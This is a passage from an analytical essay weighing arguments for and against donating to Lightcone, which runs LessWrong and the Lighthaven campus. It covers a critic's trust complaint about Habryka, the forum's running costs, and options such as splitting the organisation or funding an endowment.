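Part of Habryka's answer is that Lightcone now aims at different people. In the 2026 appeal he wrote that the best way he knew to improve the world was to help more of humanity realise that AI would be a big deal, probably soon, and to tell important decision-makers what their plans would lead to. Lightcone would then depend less on whether AI safety researchers were doing good work and more on how the public and governments reacted, and some of them might race to build AI first.

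As evidence of influence, Habryka points donors to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and an early LessWrong poster who credits Yudkowsky for his interest in general AI, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who attended a CFAR workshop in 2015. Someone who thinks these companies endanger the world could count both men against the rationalists. But both examples predate the relaunch, so Lightcone deserves neither credit nor blame for them. Its influence on the leaders of AI companies since 2017 is much less clear.

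### Samin's case

Besides objecting to the event with Altman, Samin argues that Habryka can't be trusted with plans, that LessWrong's users have better norms and taste than Lightcone, and that Lightcone spends far more than a forum needs.

The complaint about trust rests on one conversation. By Samin's account, he told Habryka about the plans of a third party who had the same declared goals but whom Habryka disliked, hoping the two would coordinate. Right afterwards he messaged Habryka, asking him to use the information only for that purpose. Habryka replied a week later, beginning "lol, no". He said he had already told some people and was free to do so because he hadn't agreed to any conditions beforehand, though he wouldn't make the information public. Samin thinks a trustworthy person avoids making others regret confiding in him, even if he promised nothing, unless the secret conceals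 wrongdoing.

Readers on the EA Forum found this hard to judge because Samin couldn't say who the third party was or what the plans were. One reader, who also wouldn't recommend giving to Lightcone, found the case unpersuasive and wondered why anyone should care that Habryka hadn't behaved like a web novel character Samin admired. Habryka replied separately on LessWrong.

Many people would agree with Habryka on the narrow rule. Journalists, for example, generally don't let a source put a remark off the record after making it. But people may still tell less to someone who follows that rule, which matters for an organisation that runs a forum with private messages and a grant platform. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz wrote that the only restriction on taking part was trust that people would keep necessary confidences. Samin's own account suggests that Habryka does keep secrets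 he has explicitly agreed to keep, which should somewhat reassure funders and applicants who settle the terms first. Samin also asked Lightcone to promise not to read established users' messages without a reason such as suspected spam, and to publish a policy. That would be an easy way to address one of his friends' worries.

He was less sure of his view on costs, but he doubted that it should take "many hundreds of thousands of dollars" a year to run and moderate a website and add features with the community's help. As an example of misplaced effort, he said the frontpage once opened posts at the start of a tap to save a moment. On one phone browser, this stopped people from holding down a link to open it in a new tab, and the team changed it only after several users complained.

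LessWrong now costs about $1 million a year. At Lightcone's present costs for hosting, software and staff, a site with one employee would need about $350,000 a year and a site with two about $590,000. Samin is therefore right that a smaller site is possible, but his "many hundreds of thousands" would pay for only one or two people, who would have to moderate large numbers of AI-written submissions and keep the code running.

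Between 2012 and 2017, LessWrong ran cheaply on the work of donated programmers, but nobody could add the tools that moderators needed. Better AI programming assistants may now make this possible on a small budget, and the EA Forum's move to simpler software with less than one full-time engineer will test that. Comparing the two forums in a year or two would give donors better evidence than either side's guess.

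### Splitting, shrinking or endowing Lightcone

The critic who thought LessWrong harmed blogs wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations, so that people could pay for Lighthaven alone. Samin, by contrast, wouldn't feel particularly good about supporting Lighthaven but wouldn't mind paying towards the website as thanks. Since the two critics would fund opposite halves of Lightcone, there is a good case for separate accounts.

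A split could also protect LessWrong from the campus's $20 million loan. Habryka has warned that a default by Lightcone would disrupt LessWrong even if the forum's team survived. The disadvantage is that a split would make it harder for Lightcone's staff of six to move between projects, a flexibility Lightcone values above almost everything else. This flexibility let web developers renovate a hotel and drop other work for *AI 2027*. Inkhaven also needed both a campus and a website.

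Accepting gifts restricted to one project would be simpler but might have little effect on spending. If LessWrong costs $1 million and donors restrict $600,000 to it, Lightcone can move $600,000 of other money to the campus. The restriction changes spending only if restricted gifts exceed what Lightcone would have spent on LessWrong anyway.

Lightcone could charge more at Lighthaven, where customers get more value than they pay for. Charging for LessWrong would be much harder, because its most influential readers may never log in. One donor recommended monthly gifts instead of yearly ones, because a charity can plan around a predictable income. Monthly gifts wouldn't raise more money by themselves, but they would make the annual threat of closure less sudden.

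One reader's plan B was a separate AI safety forum paid for by Coefficient Giving, which might escape the rationalists' reputation. But it would start without their archive or readers, and if it drew half the conversation away, neither site would be the common meeting place that Salamon wanted. Smaller experiments would each cost less. *Open Thread 438* announced Surplus, an incubator by Austin Chen of Manifund that offered ten founders $100,000 each to build software in the public interest, including community infrastructure. Together, the ten attempts would cost $1 million, about what LessWrong spends in a year, and most start-ups fail.

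An endowment would end the appeals. Lightcone used about $2.1 million of donations for its normal work in 2025. At a yearly payout of 4%, covering that would take an endowment of $52.5 million. Paying off Lighthaven's loan, as Mowshowitz suggests, would take $20 million and save $1 million a year. Covering the remaining $1.1 million a year would then take an endowment of $27.5 million.

People who expect the important decisions about AI to be made within a few years have little reason to put $47.5 million into an endowment meant to last decades. With an endowment, Lightcone would also no longer have to persuade donors each December, and some donors may want to keep that requirement given how sharply Habryka changed his mind about the offices.

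### Facts and values

Some of these disputes would shrink if people had better evidence, and others wouldn't.

| Dispute | Mostly about | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How fast LessWrong's returns fall | Facts | Its quality after a large rise or cut in staff |
| Whether it takes writing from blogs | Facts | A survey of where its authors would otherwise publish |
| Whether a cheap forum would do | Facts | The EA Forum's results with a small team |
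| Whether the rationalists put politicians off | Facts | Interviews with officials and their staff |
| Whether users owe Lightcone money | Values | Nothing measurable |
| Whether to take money from AI companies | Both | Evidence on recruiting events would help |
| Whether to keep a secret one never promised to keep | Values | Nothing measurable |

Even with better evidence on the factual questions, people would still disagree about how much the answers matter. Suppose interviews showed that Lightcone's reputation drives away one in ten sympathetic officials. Kokotajlo might think this a serious loss, while a donor who values a forum where people can say unpopular things might gladly accept it.

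Lightcone's supporters and critics also disagree about how to act when they can't know its long-term effects. Kokotajlo thinks nobody can say how Lightcone's influence will turn out in the long run, so he relies on the character of its people, which he considers good. Samin also judges by character, but he has a low opinion of the man in charge. A donor who has met neither has to decide which of them to believe, or look for a charity whose results are easier to check.
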